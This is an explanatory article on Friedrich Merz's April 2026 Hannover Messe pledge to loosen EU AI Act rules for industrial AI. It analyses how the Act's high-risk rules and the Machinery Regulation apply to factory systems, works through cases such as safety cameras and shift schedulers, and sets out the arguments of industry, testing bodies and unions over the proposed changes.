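# Friedrich Merz's Hannover Messe speech of April 2026 on EU rules for industrial AI

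## What Merz said in Hannover and the background to it

Friedrich Merz, chancellor of Germany since May 2025, leads the centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and governs in coalition with the Social Democrats. On Sunday 19 April 2026 he opened the Hannover Messe, an annual trade fair for manufacturing technology, and promised to press for looser European Union rules on artificial intelligence. He said industrial AI should be taken out of those rules altogether if possible. The term refers to AI that manufacturers use to make things or build into industrial products, such as software that predicts when a machine will need repair, or a camera system that guides a robot arm. It is a political label, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains no such category.

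The 79th Hannover Messe ran from 20 to 24 April under the motto "Think Tech Forward". About 4,000 companies took part according to the German Federal Government's *Technological progress and digital transformation* (2026), or a little over 3,000 according to heise online's *Merz and Lula open Hanover Fair 2026* (2026). Brazil was the partner country, as it had been in 1980, when the fair first had one, so its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, opened the fair with Merz. The Brazilian newspaper O Popular reported that Merz received Lula with military honours at Herrenhausen Palace and that the two met twice before giving their speeches in the early evening. Lula reminded the audience that Brazil's military dictatorship had jailed him in 1980 for leading strikes.

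Much of the evening had little to do with AI. Merz spoke about the energy crisis that followed the conflict over the Strait of Hormuz and said he would soon convene the National Security Council to discuss it. He praised the EU's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, which was to take effect provisionally on 1 May. Lula called the American and Israeli war against Iran "madness", the news agency dpa reported in *Friedrich Merz* (2026).

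The Chancellery offers a German transcript of Merz's speech and a short English summary, the German Federal Government's *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (2026). The summary has sections on Brazil, the application of AI, and security of supply. The AI section includes Merz's prediction that AI will make industry more efficient and more competitive. But the summary omits his pledge on EU rules, the one sentence that made news, so anyone who relied on the official English version would have missed it. An editor may simply have wanted a short text.

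### The wording of the pledge

*Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* (Edinger, 2026), an article in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*, contains the German sentence. The article is hostile to the plan and wrongly dates the speech to Saturday. Two English versions circulated, and they differ in ways that affect the meaning. One is in *Chancellor Merz*, translated from a German report by the technology news site heise online. The other, probably more widely read, is in Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*.

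| German wording in Edinger | heise online | Reuters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "erleichtern" (to ease) | "making European AI regulation easier" | "ease the regulatory burden" |
| "wenn möglich" (if possible) | "if possible" | "where possible" |
| "herauszulösen" (to detach, to take out) | "freeing industrial AI" | "exempt industrial AI" |
| "zu engen Korsett" (too tight a corset) | "too narrow corset" | "straightjacket that is too tight" |

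In that sentence, Merz promised to push for easing European AI rules in general and, "if possible", for taking industrial AI out of them. The first promise is firmer because it has no condition attached. Both use the German verb "sich einsetzen" (to press for something), which commits the speaker only to making an effort. As chancellor, he could hardly have offered more, since no national government can amend an EU law by itself.

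Reuters' "where possible" shifts the sense a little. It suggests that some industrial AI would leave the rules and some would stay, while "if possible" puts the whole step in doubt. "Exempt" is a bigger change. It is a legal term, usually "ausnehmen" in German. The verb in Merz's quotation, "herauslösen", is looser and allows at least two courses. Lawmakers could free industrial AI from any duties specific to AI, or they could move those duties out of the AI Act and into the safety laws that already govern machines and other products, so manufacturers would still have to meet them.

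Edinger took Merz's words to mean a blanket exemption and objected that this would remove far more than paperwork. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, and Edinger argued that such a ban should apply in factories as much as in homes. That is a fair objection to the literal wording, but none of the quoted passages suggests that Merz had the bans in mind, and the industry associations that wanted the change complained about having to satisfy two sets of rules for one product.

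Germans often use "corset" for rules that leave little room to move. The "straitjacket" in the Reuters dispatch is a harsher image than the one the Hannover audience heard, because people force a straitjacket on someone to stop them moving at all.

### His reasons

In the reported passages, Merz objected to the existing rules because of their age. In heise online's translation, he said that Europe could not go on "as was planned in Brussels many years ago", when the planners had no idea how widely AI would be used.

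Merz's complaint has some merit. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and the law entered into force in August 2024. But the negotiators were still at work when the chatbots arrived, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind of AI that underlies them. The complaint is weaker still for factories, because machine vision, industrial robots and predictive maintenance were established products in 2021, and the Commission's first draft already covered AI in machinery. Such systems have since become more capable and more firms use them, which may well be a reason to revise the rules, though not the one Merz gave.

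The German government took part in the negotiations throughout, so it is also slightly misleading to say that "Brussels" planned all this. Edinger recalls that Germany, France and Italy won numerous exceptions and softer terms near the end. Merz's predecessor, Olaf Scholz, was chancellor at the time.

Merz then said AI would bring greater efficiency and productivity, better use of resources and, "above all", lower costs, and would make industrial production more competitive. The published passages contain no figures or dates for these gains, and no estimate of what the AI Act costs a manufacturer. Even if AI can bring these benefits, it does not follow that the EU's rules keep firms from them, or that firms would gain them if the rules were removed.

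Reuters opened its dispatch by paraphrasing Merz as saying that industrial AI would need more regulatory freedom than other areas, "such as consumer use", to boost productivity. Neither the contrast with consumers nor the direct link from freedom to productivity appears in the sentences that Reuters, heise online and *junge Welt* quote. Merz may have said something similar elsewhere in the speech, and the contrast is a natural reading of a pledge that singles out industry, but the wording is Reuters' and it would be wrong to quote it as his. It would also be wrong to attribute to him the dispatch's last paragraph, on a German plan to raise AI computing capacity at least fourfold by 2030. Reuters added that as background, from an announcement the government had made in March.

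The quoted passages also don't define industrial AI or cite any article or annex of the AI Act that Merz wanted changed, which leaves the scope of his pledge open. Software that stops a robot from hitting a worker is plainly industrial. It is much less clear whether the term covers a program that ranks job applicants for a car plant, or the image analysis in a hospital scanner built by an engineering company. The AI Act can impose strict duties on all three, for different reasons.

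Many of his listeners had asked for roughly this. Gunther Kegel, president of the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, said before the fair that the AI Act had to become "more industry-friendly", and the association had complained for some time about double regulation. On the Monday, according to Edinger, Kegel called additional laws for industrial AI unnecessary for now. Roland Busch, the head of the engineering group Siemens, had gone further, telling Bloomberg that if the AI Act stayed as it was, a planned billion euros of AI investment would go mainly to the United States and China.

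German industry had bigger worries than the AI Act that week. At the opening ceremony Kegel asked for lower taxes, a leaner welfare state, a more flexible labour market and less bureaucracy. Peter Leibinger, president of the Federation of German Industries, said that costs in Germany were too high and called the government's announced reforms disappointing and timid. Unlike most of Kegel's requests, easing EU rules would cost the German budget next to nothing. It also suited Merz's existing position. The German Federal Government's *The time to act is now* (2026) records that he had called for a far-reaching reduction in regulation at an industry summit in Antwerp earlier in the year.

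The TÜV Association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, disagreed. At the start of the fair, it called for swift implementation of the AI Act, in line with the Commission's proposal, so that one set of rules would apply across Europe. Kloepfel Consulting's *Implement AI Act swiftly* (2026) reproduces the appeal. The association's members earn money from testing products, so they have an interest here too.

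### The "Made for Germany" speech of 20 April

On the Monday Merz spoke at the fair again, at an event titled "Industrial AI: From Strategy to Scale". It was hosted by "Made for Germany", an initiative of well over 100 companies that have announced investments of around 800 billion euros in the country. Merz first greeted Busch, one of the initiative's founders. The government published the full German text as *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz bei einer Veranstaltung* (2026). The speech is easy to confuse with the one he gave the evening before, because the subject and place are so similar.

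The Monday text mentions neither the AI Act nor an exemption for industrial AI. Merz did talk about European bureaucracy. He recalled that the leaders of all 27 member states had spent 12 February discussing only the single market and competitiveness, and said Germany had to be Europe's locomotive. He admitted that Germany had put off reforms for at least a decade. He also said he now thought the country could still catch up in quantum computing and AI, above all industrial AI, which he would not have believed a year or two earlier.

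In Hannover, Merz himself set out Germany's plan to double the connected capacity of its data centres (the electrical power available to the computers) by 2030 and at least quadruple the part that serves AI and high-performance computing. He added that large computing capacity and language models would not be enough for growth, and that Germany and Europe needed what he called sovereign access to every part of the AI supply chain, from chips and cloud services to models and data.

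Merz raised the fear of job losses unprompted. He said that while people in the room were enthusiastic about AI, many outside it were sceptical, and there was outright fear for jobs. He argued that AI had already arrived, so Germans could no longer choose whether to want it, but they could still decide how to use it and could do so while preserving production, jobs and prosperity. He expressed confidence but gave no estimate of how many jobs AI might end or create, and he announced nothing for workers who might lose theirs, beyond saying that the government stood by industry and its employees.

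He also claimed that Germany was among the leading nations in applying AI, especially in industry. A survey by the network equipment maker Cisco, which Edinger cites, gives this some support. In it, 65 per cent of German industrial firms said they used AI in production, against 61 per cent in the EU and 56 per cent worldwide. Germany's lead over the EU figure is small, and Cisco has a commercial interest because it sells equipment to such firms.

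Merz's most concrete offer of the day concerned data. He thought the greatest potential for AI probably lay in Germany's small and medium-sized companies, because they hold data they barely use. His government was open to changing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or other rules if using those data required it. The GDPR is the EU's privacy law and is separate from the AI Act. It covers a factory's records only where they relate to identifiable people, for example a log of which employee ran a machine and how fast. It does not normally cover the temperature of a bearing. Changing the GDPR would therefore do little for a machine builder's purely technical data, and it would not change the AI safety requirements that manufacturers were complaining about. "Other rules" could include the AI Act, but Merz did not say so.

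Merz gave one more speech that Monday, to German and Brazilian business leaders. The printed text, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz zur Eröffnung der 42. Deutsch-Brasilianischen Wirtschaftstage* (2026), mentions AI once, as a topic on which the two governments exchange views. Merz made the pledge on EU rules only in the Sunday speech.

### The AI Act and the talks on changing it

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies directly in every member state and sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, including the manipulative systems mentioned above. Companies may sell or use high-risk AI systems only if the systems meet strict requirements, including on training data quality, human oversight and risk management. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in managing workers, or because of the product it belongs to, for instance as a safety component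 in a machine. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must make it clear to people that they are dealing with AI. Most AI falls into none of these groups and faces almost no specific duties. The Act does not apply to military systems.

These duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. So when Merz called the corset too tight "at present", the high-risk rules, which industry complained about most, did not yet apply to any manufacturer. Firms were spending money to prepare and had reason to worry, but nobody had experience of these rules in force in a German factory. Germany was still working on the law that would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy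 networks, the main supervisor.

Changing an EU law like the AI Act involves three institutions. Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose the change. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, can each amend the proposal, and both must approve the same text. They usually settle their differences in a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which the Commission also takes part. Approval in the Council requires the votes of at least 15 states that together hold at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany has a little under a fifth of the population, the largest share of any state, but it can neither pass nor block a law alone, since a blocking minority takes at least four states. Merz also had channels outside the Council. His party, the CDU, belongs to the largest group in the Parliament, and the Commission's president,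 Ursula von der Leyen, is a CDU member.

The Commission had already proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, before Merz spoke. Its proposal, the AI omnibus, would postpone the high-risk rules, among other changes. In a letter published by the internet industry association eco, associations of digital companies credited the Commission with wanting to simplify the act and cut needless burdens, but complained that the talks were falling short of that aim. They welcomed one idea under discussion, merging the two lists of product laws in Annex I of the act. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the first list, but apply to products covered by the second only through those products' own safety laws. Moving machines from the first list to the second would be one way of doing what Merz described. In the week of the fair, Edinger reported that negotiations over exemptions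 for particular sectors were under way in the European Parliament.

Merz was therefore joining the argument late. To postpone the high-risk rules, the omnibus had to become law before they took effect on 2 August, fifteen weeks after he spoke. He had eighteen days to influence the negotiations before the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026).

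## How the AI Act applied to factory machines

On 19 April 2026, the AI Act was still in the form lawmakers had adopted two years earlier (European Parliament and Council, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). It has no chapter on factories, so manufacturers had to work out whether a given system was high-risk under Article 6, which classifies systems by product and by use.

The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for explaining both routes with practical examples. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, a month after the speech, so the firms in Merz's audience had only the text of the Act and their lawyers' interpretations of it. The draft is still the best evidence of how the Commission read the original law. It is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as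 the Commission acknowledges in the introductory part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

### The product route

Article 6(1) sets two conditions, and a system is high-risk only if it meets both.

Under the first, the AI must itself be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or its maker must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Those laws cover machinery, toys, lifts, pressure equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among others. The most important one for factories was the Machinery Directive of 2006, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists first in Section A. The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive and provides that references to the directive count as references to the regulation, so the AI Act's list would have included the regulation automatically.

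Machinery law treats software as a product only if it performs a safety function and reaches the market separately. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, class such software as a safety component, and safety components are products under that law. Most factory AI is built into a machine or performs no safety function, so its status under the AI Act depends on whether it meets that Act's own definition of a safety component.

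Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function", or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The first test depends on the maker's intent, as shown in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The second depends on what would happen if the AI went wrong, so advertising a system as an energy saver is not enough to exempt it. The European Commission gives the example of software that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to improve efficiency. The software is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. Software that only plans heating hours is not, since the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill. The danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss does not count.

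The Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" more narrowly than the AI Act did. It covers only parts that have a safety function, endanger people if they fail, and are sold separately. The Commission says that only the AI Act's definition applies to Article 6(1). Engineering firms that had known for years which of their parts were safety components therefore had to classify them again under the Act's broader definition, which has since been narrowed by amendment.

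The second condition is that the relevant product law must require a third party to take part in the conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. The third party is normally a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The law does not require a third party for most machines, and the maker carries out the whole assessment. AI in those machines was not high-risk under Article 6(1), no matter how much safety depended on it. This condition, more than the definition of a safety component, kept factory AI out of the strict rules.

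The hardest question of interpretation is whether the law "requires" a third-party assessment of certain dangerous machines, including some saws and presses. The maker of such a machine can avoid assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. (A harmonised standard is a technical standard whose followers are presumed to meet the law.) In ordinary language, the law does not require a third-party assessment of these machines, because the maker has a way to avoid one.

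The European Commission's position is that a product lawmakers singled out for closer scrutiny is high-risk even if its maker can follow standards instead of going to a notified body. The maker's choice of procedure does not change the risk class. The Commission's draft cites a recital in the EU's new toy safety law that takes the same line, but a recital in a later law about toys is weak support for a rule about metal presses. Article 43(3) of the AI Act provides a better argument. It lets the maker of a high-risk product keep the standards-based option, provided it also follows standards covering the Act's own requirements for AI. That paragraph would never apply if the option took a product out of the high-risk class, so the Commission is probably right. This was awkward for industry because the European standards bodies had not finished the AI standards. Until they did, a maker of such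 a machine with a high-risk AI component would have had to go to a notified body.

### The route through Annex III

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that make a system high-risk regardless of the product it runs on. These uses fall into eight areas, which William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Employment is the area that matters for an ordinary factory. It covers software for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance.

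In a short guide for machine and robot makers, the lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) also list "safety-critical control of systems" as an Annex III area, which could needlessly alarm a plant engineer. Annex III covers safety components used in running critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but has no general entry for industrial control software.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems in Annex III areas that pose no significant risk. A system qualifies if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, never qualifies. A provider that relies on the exception must document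 its reasoning before sale and register the system. Safety components under Article 6(1) have no equivalent exception.

### What high-risk status demanded

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A car maker that writes software for its own plant counts as a provider too. The right-hand column of the table below shows what each duty might have meant for a camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near.

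| Article | Duty | For the camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, throughout the system's life | Measure how often it misses a person, against thresholds set in advance |
| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | Train and test on people of different builds and skin colours, in real work clothes and factory lighting |
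| 11 | Write the technical documentation before sale and keep it current | Keep a file that an inspector can follow |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Record stops, faults and software changes |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions, including accuracy and known limits | Warn that steam or glare reduces detection |
| 14 | Make effective human oversight possible | Let staff see faults and halt the arm in a safe state |
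| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Withstand a dirty lens or a tampered video feed |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data and updates |

A careful maker of safety equipment does much of this anyway. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and the oversight required by Article 14 has to be proportionate to the risk and the setting. Proportionality matters in a factory because a safety stop exists for situations where a person would react too slowly, and letting an operator override it freely would be dangerous.

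Machine builders were less familiar with the Act's attention to training data and fundamental rights. Traditional machines, built from springs, relays and fixed program code, have no training data. Their risk assessments cover who could get hurt, while Article 9 also requires an assessment of risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. For the camera, the same test may cover both kinds of risk, since a detector that recognises some workers less reliably than others is both unfair and unsafe. For software that controls the temperature of a furnace, the fundamental rights assessment will usually take very little time.

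The AI Act added its requirements to the conformity assessment that providers followed under the machinery law, rather than creating a separate approval procedure for machines. After the sale, the provider had to keep monitoring the system's performance and report serious incidents. The factory's duties included following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. Systems already on the market when the rules began would face the high-risk duties only after a significant change to their design or purpose.

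### Section A and Section B

Machinery was in Section A, the first of Annex I's two lists, along with toys, lifts and medical devices. Providers of high-risk AI systems in these products had to comply with Articles 9 to 15 as well as the legislation covering the product.

Section B lists the laws on cars, tractors, aircraft, ships' equipment and railways. AI in these products can also be high-risk, but under Article 2(2) the only parts of the AI Act that then apply are the classification rule, a clause on reviewing the Act, and Articles 102 to 109, which amend the transport laws. The amendments require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it next writes detailed technical rules under those laws. Until it does, car makers do not have to meet those requirements for a car's safety AI.

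The result could look odd in a car plant. The European Commission counts a lane-keeping assistant as a safety component, because it could steer a car into a collision. That system falls under Section B, so its maker must follow vehicle law. The safety system on the robot that welds the same car falls under Section A, so its maker would have had to comply with both machinery law and the AI Act. Lawmakers treated the two differently because they did not want the AI Act to interfere with the long-standing type-approval systems for vehicles and aircraft, which have their own authorities and very detailed technical rules. They did not do so because they judged cars safer than robots. Machinery law, by contrast, sets broad safety goals and leaves the detail to standards.

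Read literally, Article 2(2) also exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from the AI Act's bans. This partly supports the concern in the *junge Welt* article about a blanket exemption, although a safety component in a car or machine is unlikely to be used to manipulate people.

The original law already addressed the complaint about double regulation. Article 8(2) let the provider of a Section A product, such as a machine builder, include the AI Act's tests, reports and documents in those the product law already required. Article 11(2) required a single set of technical documentation for both laws. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) let a firm add the AI risks to its existing risk and quality management.

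These provisions merged the paperwork but left both sets of requirements in place, with two definitions of a safety component, two families of standards and, where a notified body took part, a need for expertise in both fields. The European Commission therefore goes too far in concluding that they avoid "any possible duplication of compliance efforts". Industry and its critics disagree about what this overlap would have cost.

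### What machinery law requires by itself

The Machinery Regulation was due to apply from 20 January 2027, nine months after the speech. Until then, the 2006 directive governed new machines. The AI Act's rules for high-risk products were to follow on 2 August 2027, so manufacturers would never have had to apply them alongside the old directive. For about half a year, the Machinery Regulation alone would have covered AI in safety functions.

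The Machinery Regulation was written to account for machines that learn new actions and become more autonomous. Its recitals describe such machines and cite a 2020 Commission report that found gaps in how the old directive covered them. The basic procedure is traditional. The manufacturer assesses the risks, identifies which of the regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply, designs the machine to meet them, compiles the technical documentation, completes the conformity assessment and affixes the CE mark.

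For machines with AI, the regulation also requires the risk assessment to cover software updates that the maker foresees and any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour during its life. The maker must protect safety functions against malicious interference. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. If a factory owner changes a machine, physically or digitally, in a way its maker did not plan, and the change creates a hazard that calls for significant new protection, the owner must carry out a new conformity assessment.

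Much of Articles 9 to 15 therefore has a counterpart in the Machinery Regulation, particularly on risk assessment, documentation, logging and security. But the regulation has no detailed rules on training data quality, and it covers health and safety, not fundamental rights. Taking machines out of the AI Act would have removed the Act's training data rules and fundamental rights protections for them, unless lawmakers added these to machinery law.

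The Machinery Regulation is stricter than the AI Act in one respect. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, it requires third-party assessment for six categories of higher-risk products, even if the maker follows a standard. Four of the six are entirely mechanical: removable drive shafts, the guards for them, lifts for servicing vehicles, and cartridge-operated tools such as nail guns. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. This requirement comes from machinery law and does not depend on the AI Act.

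The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the compliance firm Cristal Standards (2025) points out. The term might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or it might also cover the far more common kind that learn during development and then stay fixed. The ordinary meaning of "evolve" favours the narrower reading, as do the recitals, which refer to machines that can learn new actions and to behaviour that evolves over the product's life. Even so, a small firm without a legal department might well pay for the outside assessment to be safe, and about 98 per cent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized.

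### Four systems on the factory floor

Some software reads a machine's vibration data to predict when a bearing will need replacing. The European Commission lists wear detection among its examples of safety functions where neglected maintenance could harm people or property, even if the software runs remotely or is supplied as an add-on. The word "property" makes it hard to tell which software is covered, because a seized bearing often wrecks the machine around it. On an ordinary pump or conveyor, though, the software is not high-risk either way, because these machines don't meet the second condition, that they need a third-party assessment. A lift that holds up cars in a repair shop does need one. If a worn part could let the car fall and the maker sells the software to prevent that, both conditions are met and the software is high-risk.

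**A camera that sorts faulty parts.** In most plants, this is the easiest of the four cases. The Commission says that quality control of aspects unrelated to safety is not a safety function. When a camera on a line of plastic casings makes a mistake, the firm ships a scratched casing or scraps a good one. A camera that inspects brake discs is a slightly harder case, because a missed crack could kill someone. But Article 3(14) refers to the product that has the AI as a component, which here is the sorting machine, not the disc. A missed crack does not make the sorting machine dangerous to the people beside it. The machine would not normally need a third-party assessment either, so the camera stays outside the high-risk class. Vehicle safety and liability law still cover the disc.

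**A system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near** plainly meets the first condition. The Commission gives a nearly identical example, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop to prevent injury. The example settles only the first condition, though many summaries call the system high-risk on that basis. The second condition depends on how the system works and how its maker sells it.

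If the system keeps learning in use, machinery law requires assessment by a notified body, and the system is high-risk on any reading. If the model is fixed but the maker sells the device separately, the device falls into a listed category, protective devices that detect people. The maker may then carry out the assessment itself by following harmonised standards, but the Commission still considers the AI high-risk. If a robot manufacturer builds a fixed model into its own robot, the result may be different, because industrial robots as such are not on the list. Provided "self-evolving" has its narrow meaning, no law requires a third-party assessment of that robot, and the system appears not to be high-risk. It is hard to see a safety reason for treating the same model differently depending on whether it is sold separately or built into a robot. A light curtain that stops the arm according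 to rules written entirely by engineers would not be an AI system, so the AI Act would not apply to it.

**A program that allocates shifts and rates workers** involves no machine, so the product route is irrelevant and whether it is high-risk depends on Annex III. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, includes a scheduler at a retail and logistics company that ranks staff by punctuality, missed shifts and managers' ratings, then gives the best shifts to those at the top. The scheduler is high-risk because it affects pay and prospects. The same program would be high-risk in a car plant, and no exception could apply because it profiles people. The employer would have to inform the workers concerned and their representatives before using it.

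By contrast, the Commission exempts a tool that turns a manufacturer's attendance records into monthly reports for managers. The tool doesn't score anyone or recommend anything, so it only prepares an assessment that people make themselves. A scheduler that assigns shifts based only on availability, not individual behaviour, would probably also fall outside the category.

The shift program also had the earliest deadline of the four, because the rules for Annex III uses were due to apply a year before those for products. Moving machinery from Section A to Section B would not have affected the program, because its status does not depend on machinery law.

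### How much industrial AI was never high-risk

The usual estimate is that 85 per cent of AI systems fall outside the Act's requirements. The Commission made this estimate while preparing its proposal and repeats it in its answers to common questions (European Commission, 2025). It covers AI systems of every kind, so it does not measure the share in factories, and it was about five years old by the time of the speech.

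Under the draft guidelines, optimising a product's performance, automation and routine quality control are not safety functions. Systems that do these things are high-risk only if their failure would endanger someone and they also meet the second condition, which most machines do not. Production planning, energy management, demand forecasting, visual inspection and most predictive maintenance were therefore already outside the high-risk rules when Merz asked for industrial AI to be taken out of them. A company's research and testing before a product reached the market were also outside those rules, except for tests in real-world conditions. The AI Act imposed little else on these uses. Its bans applied, including one on inferring workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Firms also had to make sure that staff who used AI understood it well enough, and a chatbot for technicians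 had to be recognisable as one.

The AI Act's high-risk rules often did not cover even a camera that guides a robot arm. The guidance software may well be a safety component, because a wrong movement could injure someone. But the software is not high-risk if the robot needs no third-party assessment, and machinery law still covers the fence or light curtain around the arm. The high-risk rules were aimed at a much smaller group of products, mainly AI that protects people from machines and AI in the few kinds of machine that lawmakers consider especially dangerous. The rules could be a real burden for the firms that make those products, and every other firm still had to apply the tests to find out that the rules did not cover its products.

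## The arguments for and against freeing industrial AI

The AI Act left most factory software alone, so the dispute in spring 2026 concerned a fairly small group of machines and safety devices. The associations that supported Merz rarely described it that way. They said the act made manufacturers prove the same things twice, that small firms could not afford to comply, and that investment would leave Europe. Many also argued that AI is less dangerous in factories than in consumers' hands.

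### Two sets of rules for one machine

Hartmut Rauen of the VDMA, which represents German machine builders, said Merz's call had come "at exactly the right time". He said the law already regulated machine safety strictly, including the use of AI. The Federation of German Industries, BDI (2026), had proposed in February merging the two lists in Annex I, so that AI requirements would apply to every listed product through its own safety law, as they do for cars.

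In writing, the associations asked for less than Merz had promised. In *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), a set of questions and answers dated 30 April, the electrical industry association ZVEI insisted that it was not seeking deregulation and that all the high-risk duties would remain in the product laws. This is hard to reconcile with the statement of its president, Gunther Kegel, ten days earlier that additional laws for industrial AI were unnecessary for now.

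*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body for the prevention of work accidents, describes manufacturers' fear that they would need one assessment under the AI Act for the safety component and another under machinery law for the complete machine. DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels association of technology companies and national trade bodies, said in its *Q&A* (2026), a reply to critics, that the two procedures were "legally distinct" and that firms could not merge them. But the same document later explains, correctly, that Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the AI requirements part of the product law's own procedure, and that one notified body may check both. The claim that firms must certify twice is therefore legally wrong.

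The associations had better arguments about how this single procedure would work in practice. It included all the AI Act's requirements, even where machinery law already required much the same, and gave nobody the power to remove the duplicates. A notified body could cover the AI requirements only after an authority had checked that it was competent. DIGITALEUROPE's evidence of a shortage of notified bodies comes from medicine, where only about 20 of 44 planned to apply. BDI said notified bodies for machinery were also working at capacity, but gave no numbers.

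The most serious problem was probably that the AI standards were unfinished, because many manufacturers could not assess their own machines without them. BDI counted up to 35 of these standards and said that a firm typically needs at least 12 months to implement even one. The Commission had already proposed a postponement, which would help. DIGITALEUROPE replied that manufacturers would face the same situation in 2027 or 2028. But its own solution depends on much the same work, because it expects sector committees to adapt the general AI standards to their products.

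Opponents of the merger also overstated their case. In *Offener Brief* (2026), an open letter of 11 March, the TÜV Association, the testing company DEKRA, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and six other organisations wrote that machinery law ignores central AI risks such as robustness, data governance and transparency. They were right about data governance but only partly right about robustness, because the Machinery Regulation has rules on tampering and self-evolving control systems.

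In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation describes a forklift with an AI system that detects people and brakes in an emergency. When someone walks out from among piled-up boxes, the AI misses them and the driver has to brake by hand. Without a record of what happened, nobody can tell afterwards whether the fault lay with the sensors, the training data or the AI itself. Machinery law requires such a record, but it has no detailed rule making the manufacturer check whether the training data included enough people half hidden by boxes. A careful manufacturer might well check anyway, but Article 10 of the AI Act requires it.

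The VDMA, the machine builders' association, proposed a narrower way to deal with the overlap. In a short paper written during the trilogue, it still preferred to move machinery to Section B. As a fallback, it suggested a clause under which the AI Act would not apply to the extent that a more specific product law already covered the same risks. It based this on a similar clause in the Machinery Regulation, which covers that law's overlaps with others. The clause would have removed the duplicated duties and kept the rules on training data, though each manufacturer would have had to work out which law applied to which risks. The VDMA also said it would rather keep the original provisions than accept a muddled compromise, which suggests that its members could have tolerated them.

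### Separate AI rules for each product law

Moving all of Section A, as BDI and the other associations wanted, would have affected twelve product laws. TÜV AI.Lab, a venture of the testing companies, found that eleven of them had no requirements specific to AI. Someone would have to write these requirements for lifts, toys, pressure equipment, radio equipment and the rest. The signatories of the open letter expected this to produce different standards, timetables and test procedures, leaving Europe with about a dozen AI regimes instead of one. They thought this would mean more bureaucracy, especially for small firms and start-ups.

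The TIC Council, the testing industry's international association, warned of a regulatory vacuum lasting five to ten years. On 7 April, 32 organisations, including the European consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi, warned of a "structural gap" in the protection of consumers, patients and fundamental rights. Parts of the Commission, including its AI Office, had similar doubts.

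DIGITALEUROPE answered that the Commission could add the requirements through delegated acts, which are much quicker than passing twelve new laws. It also argued that nobody considers the rules for AI in cars inconsistent with the rest of the act, although cars are in Section B. ZVEI said the approach was already working for vehicles and aviation, but that claim was premature because the AI Act's high-risk requirements had not yet taken effect through either section.

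To keep the product laws from diverging, the Parliament proposed that the Commission's rules for each sector "shall not go beyond" the AI Act. BDI wanted the same limit. This limit would stop the Commission from making the rules for lifts stricter than the AI Act, but not from making them weaker, which is what the critics feared. KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, noted in *Proposed amendments to the AI Act* that moving medical devices to Section B would subject them to "significantly fewer requirements". At least until replacement rules exist, this contradicts the associations' assurance that only the procedure would change.

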